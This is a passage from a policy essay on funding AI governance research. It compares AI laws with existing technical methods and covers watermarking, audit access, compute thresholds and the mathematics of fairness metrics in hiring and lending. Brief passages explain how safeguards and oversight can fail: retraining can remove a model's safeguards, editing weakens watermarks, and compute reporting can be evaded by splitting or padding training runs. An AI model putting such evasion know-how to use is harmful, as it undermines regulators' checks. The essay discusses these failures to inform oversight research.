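*The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) examines how the use of language models in US grant proposals correlates with the proposals' success and with later papers. It cannot establish whether the models changed the science or whether a certain kind of applicant was more likely to use them. In *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs*, Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025) reviewed four decades of evaluations of the small-business programme and called for future evaluations to examine what gets invented as well as who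 invents it. Regulators have little reason to care which firm grows, so evaluations of this kind would suit them.

### What would count as use by a regulator

A funder that counted patents would penalise researchers who give their tests away. Patents also suit some subjects better than others. Fifteen years after funding, patents had cited research from over 60% of the NIH's infectious disease grants but only about 20% of its mental health grants. Azoulay and colleagues warn against using these figures to compare how well the money worked. Fairness research is probably more like mental health research in this respect, since people rarely patent a better statistic for comparing selection rates.

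Counting papers is also a poor measure, because publications and citations don't show whether research changed what regulators do. Filippi and colleagues published a criticism of New York's hiring metric, but the city kept the metric. A technical report with few citations, however, could determine how an agency tests every product in its field.

*Science as a Public Good* (2021) broadens the count by matching scientific papers to policy documents and news as well as to patents. In its regressions across 294 research fields, all three kinds of use are separately related to funding, so patents alone miss part of what the public gets from science. But a mention in a policy document may be decoration. The events that matter to a regulator are more specific:

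- An agency adopts a test and runs it on a real product.
- A technical standard or official guidance cites the work as the basis for a particular requirement.
- An enforcement case relies on a measurement from the research, and the measurement survives the company's challenge.
- An agency drops or rewrites a bad test because a study found the fault.

FutureSearch's forecasts come close to this. They predict whether, by the end of 2028, a named outside actor will take a publicly documented action that stakes something on the project's work. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, a leading AI company or government AI safety institute must document using those tools in an official evaluation. This is a stricter test than a citation, though an advisory institute is not a regulator. For the campaign group ControlAI, a sitting parliamentarian must sign a campaign statement,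 which would not show regulatory use.

Funders also have to decide how to divide credit for a patent among the research it cites. The average patent in Azoulay and colleagues' data cites 14 publications. In one set of their estimates, $10 million yields 2.5 patents if the cited research areas share the credit and 18.4 if each gets full credit. A standard that cites forty papers raises the same problem, so a funder should choose its counting rule before it sees the results.

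Rare outcomes are harder to study. Even twenty years after funding, fewer than 5% of NIH grants had produced research cited by a patent on an approved drug. Suppose an AI funder follows 100 projects just above its funding cut-off and 100 just below, and regulators adopt tests from five of the first group and two of the second. The grants may have more than doubled the rate of adoption, but chance could easily produce the same gap. Funders would have to pool their records over several programmes and years, and track rejected applicants as well as winners.

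### How far the results carry over to AI

Medicine resembles AI in that companies pay for much of the research. In 2008, drug, biotechnology and device firms funded 59% of US medical research and the NIH funded 28%, yet public funding seems to have increased patenting by companies. The main difference is that a university biologist can study a cell without a drug company's permission, while a grant does not give an AI researcher access to a developer's model or an employer's records.

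The medical results therefore apply best to research that needs no company's consent, such as theory, statistical methods for detecting discrimination, or experiments on models that anyone can download. They are least useful for judging grants for audits of closed systems, where a legal right of access might achieve more than a larger grant.

The cost of computing power similarly limits how far the energy results apply to AI research. Howell's strong effects came from first-stage awards, which in recent years were worth about $150,000. That sum could pay for a useful study of how recruiters treat scores, but probably not for large experiments on the most capable models. So her finding that small first grants outperform large later ones is more likely to hold for fairness research and inexpensive evaluation work than for safety research that has to train large models.

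If safety researchers who fail to get grants join AI companies and keep publishing, a study that compares the papers of applicants just above and just below the funding cut-off would find that the grants made no difference. The grants may still have made a large difference to a regulator, because the researchers who missed out now work for firms that it has to check. Studies of AI grants would therefore need to record where applicants went to work and whether outsiders could still use their research.

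Some of the benefit would go to the AI companies. *Bread Upon the Waters* (2025) reviews evidence that firms gain from outside research that builds on their own, especially if they hold complementary assets such as related patents. AI companies hold the models and the computers, so they are well placed to use publicly funded safety research. This is welcome if it makes their products safer, but it is a reason for a regulator's funder to favour work that suits outsiders. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggests that universities may be particularly suited to some interpretability research.

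Grant-funded research can also take years to find a practical use. Of the NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 1985, only 20% had produced research relevant to a patent within ten years, and the share for those awarded in the early 1990s was approaching 40%. A safety test designed for one generation of language models could be obsolete long before ten years have passed. Methods for measuring unequal outcomes should last longer, because they depend on who gets the job or the loan and hardly at all on how the software works.

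## Comparing AI laws with the technical methods that exist

A regulator can find out which research it is missing by reading the laws, picking out whatever they require someone to measure or check, and asking whether anybody knows how to do it. Reuel, Soder and colleagues did this in their 2024 survey of policy documents. Studies of past grants can show how much a government gets for its research money, but not which research is missing.

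### Where the laws run ahead of the methods

The comparison covers five documents from the EU, the United States and China. The EU document is the AI Act, a binding law. The American documents are Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which is not binding. The Chinese documents are rules from 2021 on recommendation algorithms and from 2022 on "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and other AI-generated content). The comparison groups the technical requirements under four headings (data, computing power, models and outputs) and compares each one with published research.

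They found gaps under every heading. On data, the AI Act requires attention to bias and training data with "appropriate statistical properties" for the people on whom a system will be used, but there is no agreed definition of fairness to apply. The American Blueprint promises people control over how others use their data. People can't exercise that control if they can't find out whether a model learned from their data, and there are few ways to find out without access to the model's internals.

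The EU and the US both required developers to report very large training runs, but neither had a way to detect a run that a developer did not report. Both also required models to be tested for dangerous capabilities, but no test existed for many of the risks. Nobody could build a language model that reliably avoided false statements, and tools for detecting AI-generated content worked poorly on content without a hidden watermark.

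The Chinese rules require recommendation services to promote "mainstream values" and "transmit positive energy". Methods for steering a model towards chosen values exist, but users can get round them. A government could fund research to close this gap too, though many people would not want it to. A gap shows only that a rule requires more than current methods can do, and whether to close it depends on whether the rule is a good one.

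Part of the comparison went out of date in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order and ended its duties to report training runs and test results. A research programme designed around it would have lost its intended user within about 15 months of the order's signing. Methods that would be useful under several laws are a safer choice for public money.

### From a list of gaps to a research agenda

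*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* takes the next step. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues organise the missing methods by what a regulator, auditor or other outsider needs to be able to do. They call these abilities capacities:

| Capacity | Example of an unsolved problem |
|---|---|
| Assessment: finding out what a system can do and what effects it has | Judging whether a test has found most of a system's weaknesses |
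| Access: getting to the system, its data and the computers needed to study it | Letting outsiders examine a model without exposing it to theft |
| Verification: checking a particular claim | Confirming that a model learned from a stated dataset |
| Security: protecting systems from theft and tampering | Building models that resist malicious modification |
| Operationalisation: turning principles into procedures | Translating a policy goal into a technical requirement |
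| Ecosystem monitoring: following AI development and its effects | Predicting future developments and their impacts |

Assessment, access, verification and security each apply to four targets: data, computing power, models and deployment. For each combination, the catalogue explains why a policymaker would want the method, what existing methods can't do, and which questions a researcher could start on.

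Enforcing the duty to report large training runs, for example, requires someone to recognise a training run from the outside. Companies that rent out computing power already collect general information about their customers' activity, so the catalogue includes the question of whether patterns in processor use can distinguish training a model from running one or from non-AI work. It also covers whether this can be done without exposing the customer's business, and whether it would work on a customer who is trying to hide their activity.

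A separate table matches the problems to kinds of expertise. This problem suits specialists in machine learning theory, cryptography and hardware engineering, so a funder who advertised it only to AI departments would miss many of the people who could solve it.

Reuel, Soder and colleagues say the topics in their earlier comparison are illustrations, not a ranking of the most critical issues, so a funder still has to decide what to fund first. Four of the gaps are worth tracing from the legal duty to the point where the technical method fails.

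### Evaluations that predict behaviour in use

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised protocols "reflecting the state of the art". The evaluations must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

The usual approach combines benchmarks with red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Red-teaming is a search for inputs that produce harmful outputs. Other AI models can now do part of this search by writing attacks and judging the replies, but it still needs a lot of human labour and can never cover every possible input. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues calculate that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could receive about 10⁹⁴ different strings of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with an estimated 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe.

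Testers therefore have to sample. If they sent a model 1,000 requests, randomly sampled from what users ask, and got no harmful answers, they could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below about 0.3%. A service that handles a million requests a day could still give up to about 3,000 harmful answers daily. Test requests are usually nothing like a random sample, because outsiders can't see what users ask. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues knew of no provider that had made its records of real conversations widely available, even in a form that protected users' privacy.

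A test that finds no dangerous ability is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have phrased the request badly. Behavioural tests therefore give only a lower bound on what a model can do. High scores can overstate ability, since many benchmarks are public and a model may have seen the answers in training. Even if it hasn't, the benchmark may not measure what it was meant to. For instance, correct answers to exam questions are uncertain evidence of understanding.

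Researchers can partly deal with leaked answers by writing a new benchmark of equal difficulty and checking which models' scores drop sharply, generating new variants of each question from a template, or keeping the questions private. To check whether a test works, they can build a small model with a known flaw and see if the test detects it. This method doesn't work for abilities that appear only in the most capable models.

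The main change in 2026 expanded the opportunities for testing. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, extends testing in real-world conditions to high-risk AI built into regulated products, as well as the standalone high-risk systems already covered. A manufacturer can now, with safeguards, try a product with its intended users before selling it. This should improve predictions about a system with one purpose, but it helps much less with a general-purpose model, which people will use for tasks that no trial included.

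### Checking how much computing power went into a model

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer must then notify the European Commission. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill on the most capable models, would set its threshold at 10²⁶.

The calculation itself is simple:

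training compute = chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × time

If a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second but is used at 40% of that speed, the total is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ calculations. This is over the European threshold and under the American one. But every number in the formula comes from the developer. If the developer divides the work equally among four cloud companies, each sees less than 9 × 10²⁴ calculations and has no reason to think anyone has crossed the European threshold.

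In 2024, Reuel, Soder and colleagues concluded that there was no method to verify whether someone was training a large model. Researchers had proposed chips that count and report their own calculations, or that stop at a limit. Training might also be recognised from cloud companies' records, but customers could defeat this by adding pointless calculations or spreading the work around.

Another idea is to have the developer prove how it made the model. In the protocol that Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues discuss, the developer hands over the training data, the code and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the verifier checks that the data would have produced the model. The protocol can miss small amounts of harmful data. It also requires the developer to reveal most of its secrets, and it doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error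 and the data doesn't exist in advance.

That last limit has become more important because the FRONTIER Act would count reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning towards the 10²⁶ threshold. A verifier would have to add up the computation from several stages of training, possibly over years, and the most fully specified protocol covers only some of those stages.

Progress on the legal side has come mostly from avoiding the problem. The FRONTIER Act combines the compute threshold with financial ones. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over three years. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Accountants have known how to check revenue and spending for a long time, and few companies could hide a $10 billion research budget. (The method would be much less use against a foreign government or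 a secret project.)

The compute threshold has a flaw that better verification wouldn't fix. The official in charge could raise the threshold but not lower it. If researchers find ways to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, those models will fall below the threshold, and only Congress could change the law to cover them.

### Marks that identify AI-made content

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic content so that others can detect it. Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force, only called for standards and techniques for doing this. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, some visible and others hidden in the file.

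A watermark is a hidden mark in the content itself. In a simple design for text, the developer uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves and adjusts the model to favour words from one half. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count the favoured words. In 200 words of unwatermarked text, about 100 should come from the favoured half, give or take 7 or so. If 140 do, the chance of that happening by luck is roughly one in a hundred million.

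The method is less reliable for short texts. A 20-word message with the same proportion of favoured words would contain 14, and chance alone would produce at least that many about once in 17 times. Editing also weakens the method. If someone replaces half the words in the 200-word passage at random, the expected number of favoured words falls to 120. Ordinary prose reaches that number by chance about once in 350 times, so a university that treated it as proof would wrongly accuse about 30 of every 10,000 honest students.

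Watermarks also can't help identify text from a model that doesn't add them, and anyone who downloads a model and runs it privately can leave them out. The alternative is to detect AI-made content from its general style or appearance, which Reuel, Soder and colleagues found difficult for every kind of content. They expected it to stay difficult as generated images, sound and video improve.

A strong watermark in a long text is good evidence that AI generated it, but a missing watermark proves nothing. An inspector can check whether a known company marks its own products by generating some text and testing it. Watermarks are not enough to identify a deepfake from an anonymous account. More research could make them harder to remove, but unmarked models would still exist. A method that proves where authentic material came from might be more useful than another watermark for protecting voters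 or victims of fraud.

### Audits without full access to the model

New York's hiring law and the AI Act both rely on people outside the developer being able to check a system. How much they can learn depends on what access they have. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access includes the weights and the internal calculations. Many arrangements fall in between, such as seeing the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or retraining a copy.

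Black-box testing is cheap and exposes little of the model's inner workings, but it can mislead. An auditor may find that a model refuses every dangerous request without learning whether an hour of retraining would remove the refusals. The results also give the developer little help in finding the cause of a fault. A second auditor cannot always repeat the test, because companies update their models without notice and withdraw the old version.

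More access to models also creates risks. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues report that researchers worked out details of a commercial model's internal structure from its output probabilities alone, although it is unclear how serious a threat this is in practice. Some services that let customers retrain a model also let them remove its safeguards.

One promising method combines secure hardware with cryptography. The developer loads the encrypted model into a protected area of a chip, and the auditor sends in the tests. The chip runs them and releases only the approved results, which keeps the weights hidden from the auditor and the tests hidden from the developer. A useful system would have to leak nothing in either direction, keep the developer's security intact and be easy to set up. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues found preliminary work on it but no established practice. Medicine is further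 ahead. OpenSAFELY, a British platform, lets researchers analyse patients' records in place without seeing the raw data.

The most concrete progress on auditor access in 2026 is a US House of Representatives bill that would entitle an auditor to the unredacted records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for the work. The developer could insist that the auditor work on its premises and take nothing away. If Congress passes the bill, an auditor could examine a model under those conditions without waiting for better cryptography.

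The words "reasonably necessary" still leave a research question open, because nobody has established which conclusions require which kind of access. When an auditor asks for the weights and the developer says that black-box testing is enough, neither can point to much evidence. A study that ran the same audit at several levels of access, on models with planted faults, would give a regulator grounds for deciding between them, and it could use models that anyone can download.

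Access to personal data matters as much for fairness as access to model weights does for safety. The EU's Omnibus now lets companies that use high-risk systems, not only those that build them, process sensitive data such as ethnicity under strict conditions to detect and correct bias.

### What missing standards did to the European timetable

The AI Act's high-risk category includes software for hiring, education and financial services, so much of the Act's protection against discrimination depends on the high-risk rules. The Digital Omnibus postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date the Omnibus came into force, just before the 2 August deadline that lawmakers were trying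 to beat.

The EU AI Act sets out what a high-risk system must achieve, and European standards are supposed to specify how. A company that follows the relevant harmonised standard (one that the EU has recognised) is legally presumed to comply. Without the standards, companies would have to work out for themselves what "appropriate statistical properties" means, without knowing whether the authorities would agree.

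The preamble to the European Union law attributes the delay both to late standards and to member states being late to set up their authorities and their systems for checking products. More research would not have made a ministry appoint a regulator any sooner. The late standards may not reflect a lack of research either, since a standards committee can spend years failing to agree on a test that works. The delay is strong evidence that a detailed law is hard to put into effect without an agreed method, but weaker evidence that a lack of research held up the method.

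The European Commission, which drafted the Omnibus, had wanted a more flexible timetable. According to *Digital omnibus on AI*, by the law firm CMS, the duties would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible start dates. Those dates became fixed instead, so companies know when the duties will begin, but the rules can no longer take effect sooner if standards are ready early.

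### Audit laws and bills in the United States

American lawmakers have relied more on auditors than on official standards. Illinois has scheduled audits from 2028, so auditors and officials have until then to settle what an audit should examine and what counts as a pass. California's register of AI auditors is little more than a directory unless there is also a method for telling competent auditors from incompetent ones.

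The FRONTIER Act is the most ambitious of these efforts. Its leading sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It contains two quite different kinds of check.

Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year to report whether they had followed it. Such audits need little new science. If the plan requires a test before each release, an auditor can look for the test report and its date. However, a company with a weak plan could pass easily, because the auditor checks only whether the company followed it.

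Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by a government official, to judge whether the plan is good enough. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. There is no accepted way to calculate either the benefits or the risks. Jones had to assume a range for the probability of extinction in his model of safety spending. A verifier would face the same problem with each new AI model, while the company waited for a decision.

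The US House of Representatives bill leaves this problem to the verifiers. Each applicant for a licence would propose its own tests and measurements and explain how it would keep them up to date. The official could grant the licence only if every part of the proposal was adequate to ensure that the models met the standard. A verifier would lose its licence if technology made its methods obsolete. It would also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had spotted the fault and the developer had ignored its advice.

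The duty to hire a verifier would begin at least a year after the first licensed verifier was ready to take on work. If the official applied the test strictly and no applicant had an adequate method, the duty would never begin. The bill could therefore become law while its most demanding check went unused for years. Its sponsors could not be sure of avoiding this without funding to develop the missing methods.

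The bill doesn't cover discrimination, because a catastrophic risk has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Software that unfairly rejects 100,000 job applicants meets neither condition. Europe has also postponed its high-risk rules, so new legal demand for audit methods in 2026 is mostly for safety, and a funder who followed only that demand would neglect fairness.

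### Should the law wait for the methods?

According to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on digital omnibus gets green light*, the European delay is meant to postpone the duties until the necessary standards exist. There is a good case for this, because a company can't comply with a requirement that nobody can define, and an authority can't fairly punish it for failing. Reuel, Soder and colleagues add that badly designed rules can burden research and favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers, without making any product safer.

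Supporters of the FRONTIER Act take the opposite view. Fathom, an organisation that advocates independent verification, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislation, so lawmakers should set the goal and let competing verifiers improve the methods. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King, who works at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, likewise prefers licensed verifiers to detailed technical standards in the law. On this view, a legal duty creates customers whose payments fund the research.

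New York City has already tried something similar on a small scale. Its hiring law created a market for bias audits where there had been little demand. But employers bought the audits to comply with the law, and the cheapest way to comply was to calculate the flawed ratio in the city's rule, so the quality of audits did not improve.

The FRONTIER Act addresses this by making verifiers with poor methods liable to lose their licences. But the threat works only if poor methods are detected, and the catastrophes that would expose them are rare. If a verifier's methods were so weak that each year brought a 1% chance of a disaster that exposed them, it would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Verifiers would also be competing for business from developers, who choose their own verifier and may prefer a lenient one. The bill's conflict-of-interest rules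 reduce the pressure to be lenient but don't remove it. A market in fairness audits, which the bill unfortunately leaves out, would get much faster feedback, because investigators can later check thousands of hiring decisions for discrimination.

The official who licenses verifiers would also need a way to tell good methods from bad. The bill provides for expert panels, but the experts would need evidence, such as results from trials in which several verifiers examine the same model with the same hidden faults. Verifiers have little reason to pay for trials in which they might do badly, so comparative testing is a good use of public money even if private verifiers develop all the methods.

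Whether the law or the research should come first depends on what is missing. If access is missing, a law can supply it almost at once, and waiting for research achieves nothing. If agreement is missing, a deadline helps, because committees tend to finish when they have to. But a deadline can't guarantee a robust watermark or a believable estimate of the chance of catastrophe, because people still have to invent them. In those cases, a government that wants to legislate early would do better to start funding the research on the day it publishes the bill and, in the meantime, to impose duties it can already check, such as keeping records, allowing inspection and reporting incidents.

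Making a rule wait for standards is also risky if the regulated companies help to write them. Reuel, Soder and colleagues note that standards bodies rely heavily on experts from industry. That does little harm when everyone wants the same thing, such as plugs that fit. But when a standard determines how much a company must spend on safety, the company's experts have a reason to weaken it, and if the law can't start until the standard is finished, they also have a reason to delay it. Setting a date when the law takes effect even if the standard isn't finished removes the reason for delay. To counter the pressure for weak standards, a government could pay independent scientists and people from affected groups to sit on the committees, a cheap form of research funding that is rarely counted as such.

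Companies also object to the duties themselves. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry criticism of the auditing and data-sharing requirements in an earlier draft from June 2026. Better methods could address part of this criticism by making audits cheaper and less intrusive.

### How far to trust a list of gaps

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues warn that solving every problem in their catalogue would not solve AI governance, and they reject the idea that technical fixes alone can settle social questions. Some of the solutions would conflict. For example, wide access to a model makes it harder to keep secure. Others could do harm, such as a chip that reports large training runs to a regulator but could also let a government spy on people using such chips for legitimate work.

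The catalogue is addressed partly to research funders, and some of the researchers who compiled it could receive any funding that follows. Nothing suggests that they invented the gaps. Anyone can check whether a robust watermark exists, and the EU's own legislators have since blamed missing standards for the delay to their law.

The bias is more likely to be in what they looked for. Technical researchers who compare a law with the state of technology will find missing technology. They are less likely to notice that lawmakers could redraft the rule to avoid needing it, as the FRONTIER Act partly does by counting dollars as well as calculations, or that the regulator's main problem isn't technical, such as a complaints line that nobody answers. The comparison also didn't include laws in other fields. Older laws on food, aircraft and chemicals have surely contained requirements that nobody could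 fully test at the time. A list of AI's gaps can't show whether AI is unusual in this respect or how often regulators managed anyway.

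## Fairness tests: mathematical limits, legal standards and field audits

Laws that require fair AI rarely define fairness, and several reasonable definitions contradict each other. The contradiction is mathematical, so better software won't remove it.

### Why the metrics conflict

The proofs arose from a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. ProPublica reporters found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, which made the program, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of black and white defendants with that rating went on to reoffend.

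Both claims were true. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained why with one equation:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who have the property being predicted, such as reoffending, repaying a loan or being able to do a job. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the property. FPR is the share of people without it whom the tool flags, and FNR is the share of people with it whom the tool misses. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their FPRs, FNRs or both must differ. Chouldechova's data covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with base rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

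Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: a score of 30% means a 30% chance in each group (calibration), people who have the property being predicted get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who lack it. A scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and can come close to meeting them only if it is close to one of those cases. The proof applies to human judges as much as to software.

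Suppose a hiring tool selects 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones in both groups, but the groups differ in how many applicants are qualified:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and selected | 5 | 8 |
| Total selected | 45 | 24 |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

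The error rates are equal, yet an employer has more reason to doubt a selected applicant from group B. The impact ratio is 24 ÷ 45 = 0.53, well under the four-fifths guideline. US agencies adopted this rule of thumb in 1978 and generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

Each correction makes the results worse on another measure. To make selection equally reliable in both groups without missing more qualified people, the tool would have to cut group B's false positive rate from 10% to 2.5%. It would then select 18 people from B, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.40. To reach a ratio of 0.8 instead, the employer could select 36 people from B, but at least 16 would be unqualified. Or it could select only 30 people from A, but then at most 60% of A's qualified applicants would be selected, compared with 80% of B's.

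Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately did not recommend which condition to give up. That choice depends on whose mistakes matter more, and it belongs to lawmakers and courts, but researchers can check the base rates. If "qualified" means that past managers gave someone a good rating, part of the gap between 50% and 20% may come from how those managers rated people.

### What discrimination law measures

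US law bans both disparate treatment (deciding on the basis of race, sex and so on) and disparate impact. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes how a disparate-impact case proceeds. The applicant first shows a gap in outcomes. The employer or lender can answer that the practice serves a legitimate business need, but the applicant can still win by producing an alternative that meets the need equally well with a smaller gap.

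The four-fifths guideline applies only to the first step, so a ratio of 0.53 is grounds for a challenge but doesn't settle it. The tool in the example has equal error rates, but these are not a defence in themselves. The employer would have to show that the tool's selections predict job performance.

Lending law comes closer to calibration. According to *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, creditworthiness is the only business objective that courts have accepted as a reason for unequal lending outcomes. The audit therefore compared loan profits by group. Loans to Black borrowers earned less than loans to other racial groups, and loans to men earned less than loans to women, which suggests that the risk model underestimated the risk for Black borrowers and men. Adding race and gender to the model would correct the error but break fair-lending law.

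The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 is structured similarly to the American doctrine. A neutral practice is indirect discrimination if it puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. The directive has no equivalent of the four-fifths figure, so an auditor who reports 0.53 to a European authority can't say whether the gap is large enough to matter legally.

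The American four-fifths threshold may not last either. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) interpretation of job discrimination law was unconstitutional. Its opinion named the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. The Justice Department said the EEOC's guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of intent.

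Other agencies have moved the same way. The federal personnel office dropped the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring rules on 31 July, although NT Lakis, in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, expects little practical effect on private employers. National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projects final action in November 2026 on withdrawing its interpretive parts of the guidelines, with effect from January 2027. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, has removed disparate-impact liability from its main equal-credit rule.

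Former agency leaders dispute the legal opinion. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. They also object to the opinion's presumption that hiring procedures are job-related unless no link to the job is plausible. Under that standard, better statistics would seldom help a rejected applicant, because almost any tool has some plausible link to the job.

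The statutes remain in force, and private plaintiffs, states and cities can use them or rely on state and local laws. But the main federal agencies that use this research are ceasing to do so, which gives funders another reason to prefer methods that a state agency or a European authority could also use.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Developers can usually build many models that are equally accurate overall but make different mistakes about different people. Some will have smaller gaps between groups than others, so a firm that compares them may be able to reduce a disparity with little or no loss of accuracy.

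A firm might object that its tool couldn't be this accurate without the gap. Laufer and colleagues give a formula for checking this, which the hiring example can illustrate. If a tool's usefulness is the share of qualified people it selects minus the share of unqualified people it selects, this tool scores 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. Someone who knew exactly who was qualified could select all 70 qualified applicants plus 30 unqualified ones from group B. That makes 50 from each group, with a usefulness of 1 − 30/130 = 0.77. So a gap in selection rates isn't mathematically necessary at the tool's level of accuracy, though this solution has very unequal error rates. No real employer has perfect information, however, and Laufer and colleagues warn that such alternatives may be hard to find.

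They also prove that finding the least discriminatory model can take an impractical amount of computation, but that a firm with full information about the population can efficiently get very close. In an experiment on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records, they retrained a model up to 100 times on random resamples of the data and kept the version with the smallest gap on separate evaluation data. On average, trying more versions reduced the gap on fresh data without reducing usefulness.

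Judging someone else's alternative is harder. A plaintiff who has seen the data can fit a rule to the people in it, so that the rule is perfectly accurate on the firm's old records and shows no disparity among its recent applicants, but is useless for anyone new. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court has to ask whether an alternative would reasonably be expected to work in future. A regulator could make that question easier to answer by requiring firms to set aside a sealed sample before they launch a model.

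Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about US lenders' practices. Most of those who described a search for fairer models said their firms remove one input at a time and retrain the model. A few firms generate thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1–2% of the best performer.

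There is constant conflict over how much model performance to give up to reduce disparities. One interviewee had heard modellers argue that a change in the sixth decimal place of an accuracy measure was meaningful. Another pointed out that firms let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, so they could tolerate a similar loss to reduce a disparity. Several wanted the regulator to give a figure for the acceptable loss. Researchers could use data from many lenders to estimate how much disparity each level of loss would remove, but a regulator would still have to choose the level.

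Out of legal caution, many lenders keep racial data away from the people who build their models, which makes the search for a fairer model harder. A modeller may be told that a model failed the fairness test but not be allowed to see the results. One lender gives its modellers an automatic bias estimator but limits how often they can run it, in case they use it to infer the demographic data.

### Testing without records of race or sex

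Lenders mostly can't ask borrowers their race, so many infer it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines surname and address. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are black and half are white. If a neighbourhood is home to 0.3% of the country's black population and 0.1% of its white population, someone with that surname who lives there is three times as likely to be black as white, so the chance that they are black is 75%. An auditor can count that person as three quarters of a black applicant and a quarter of a white one.

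This works acceptably for averages over many people, but it can mislead if black applicants in mostly white areas fare differently from black applicants elsewhere. New York's auditors are not allowed to infer race or sex, so they leave out anyone whose group is unknown.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected 116 audits published under New York's law between July 2023 and early November 2024. Of these, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To measure how much the missing data could matter, they calculated how far each group's impact ratio could move if every unknown applicant belonged to that group.

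For example, if an audit identifies 100 women, of whom 40 advanced, and 50% of men advanced, the reported ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.8. If another 20 applicants of unknown sex were all women, the women's rate could be from 40 ÷ 120 to 60 ÷ 120, so the ratio could be between 0.67 and 1.0.

With this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the unknown applicants probably don't all belong to one group. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure would be 28%. Neither figure shows that the tools discriminated, but a published ratio just above 0.8 isn't reassuring.

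The range would be much narrower if one more line in the rule required auditors to publish how many of the unknown applicants advanced. The employer or vendor already knows this number, so the change would need no new research. If 8 of the 20 advanced, the women's ratio in the example could only lie between 0.71 and 0.89, with the men's rate held at 50%.

### How many applicants a finding needs

A standard approximation gives the number of applicants needed in each group to tell a real gap from chance:

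n ≈ 7.84 × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

The selection rates are r₁ and r₂. The constant 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none.

| Selection rates | Impact ratio | Applicants needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 24% | 0.53 | about 80 |
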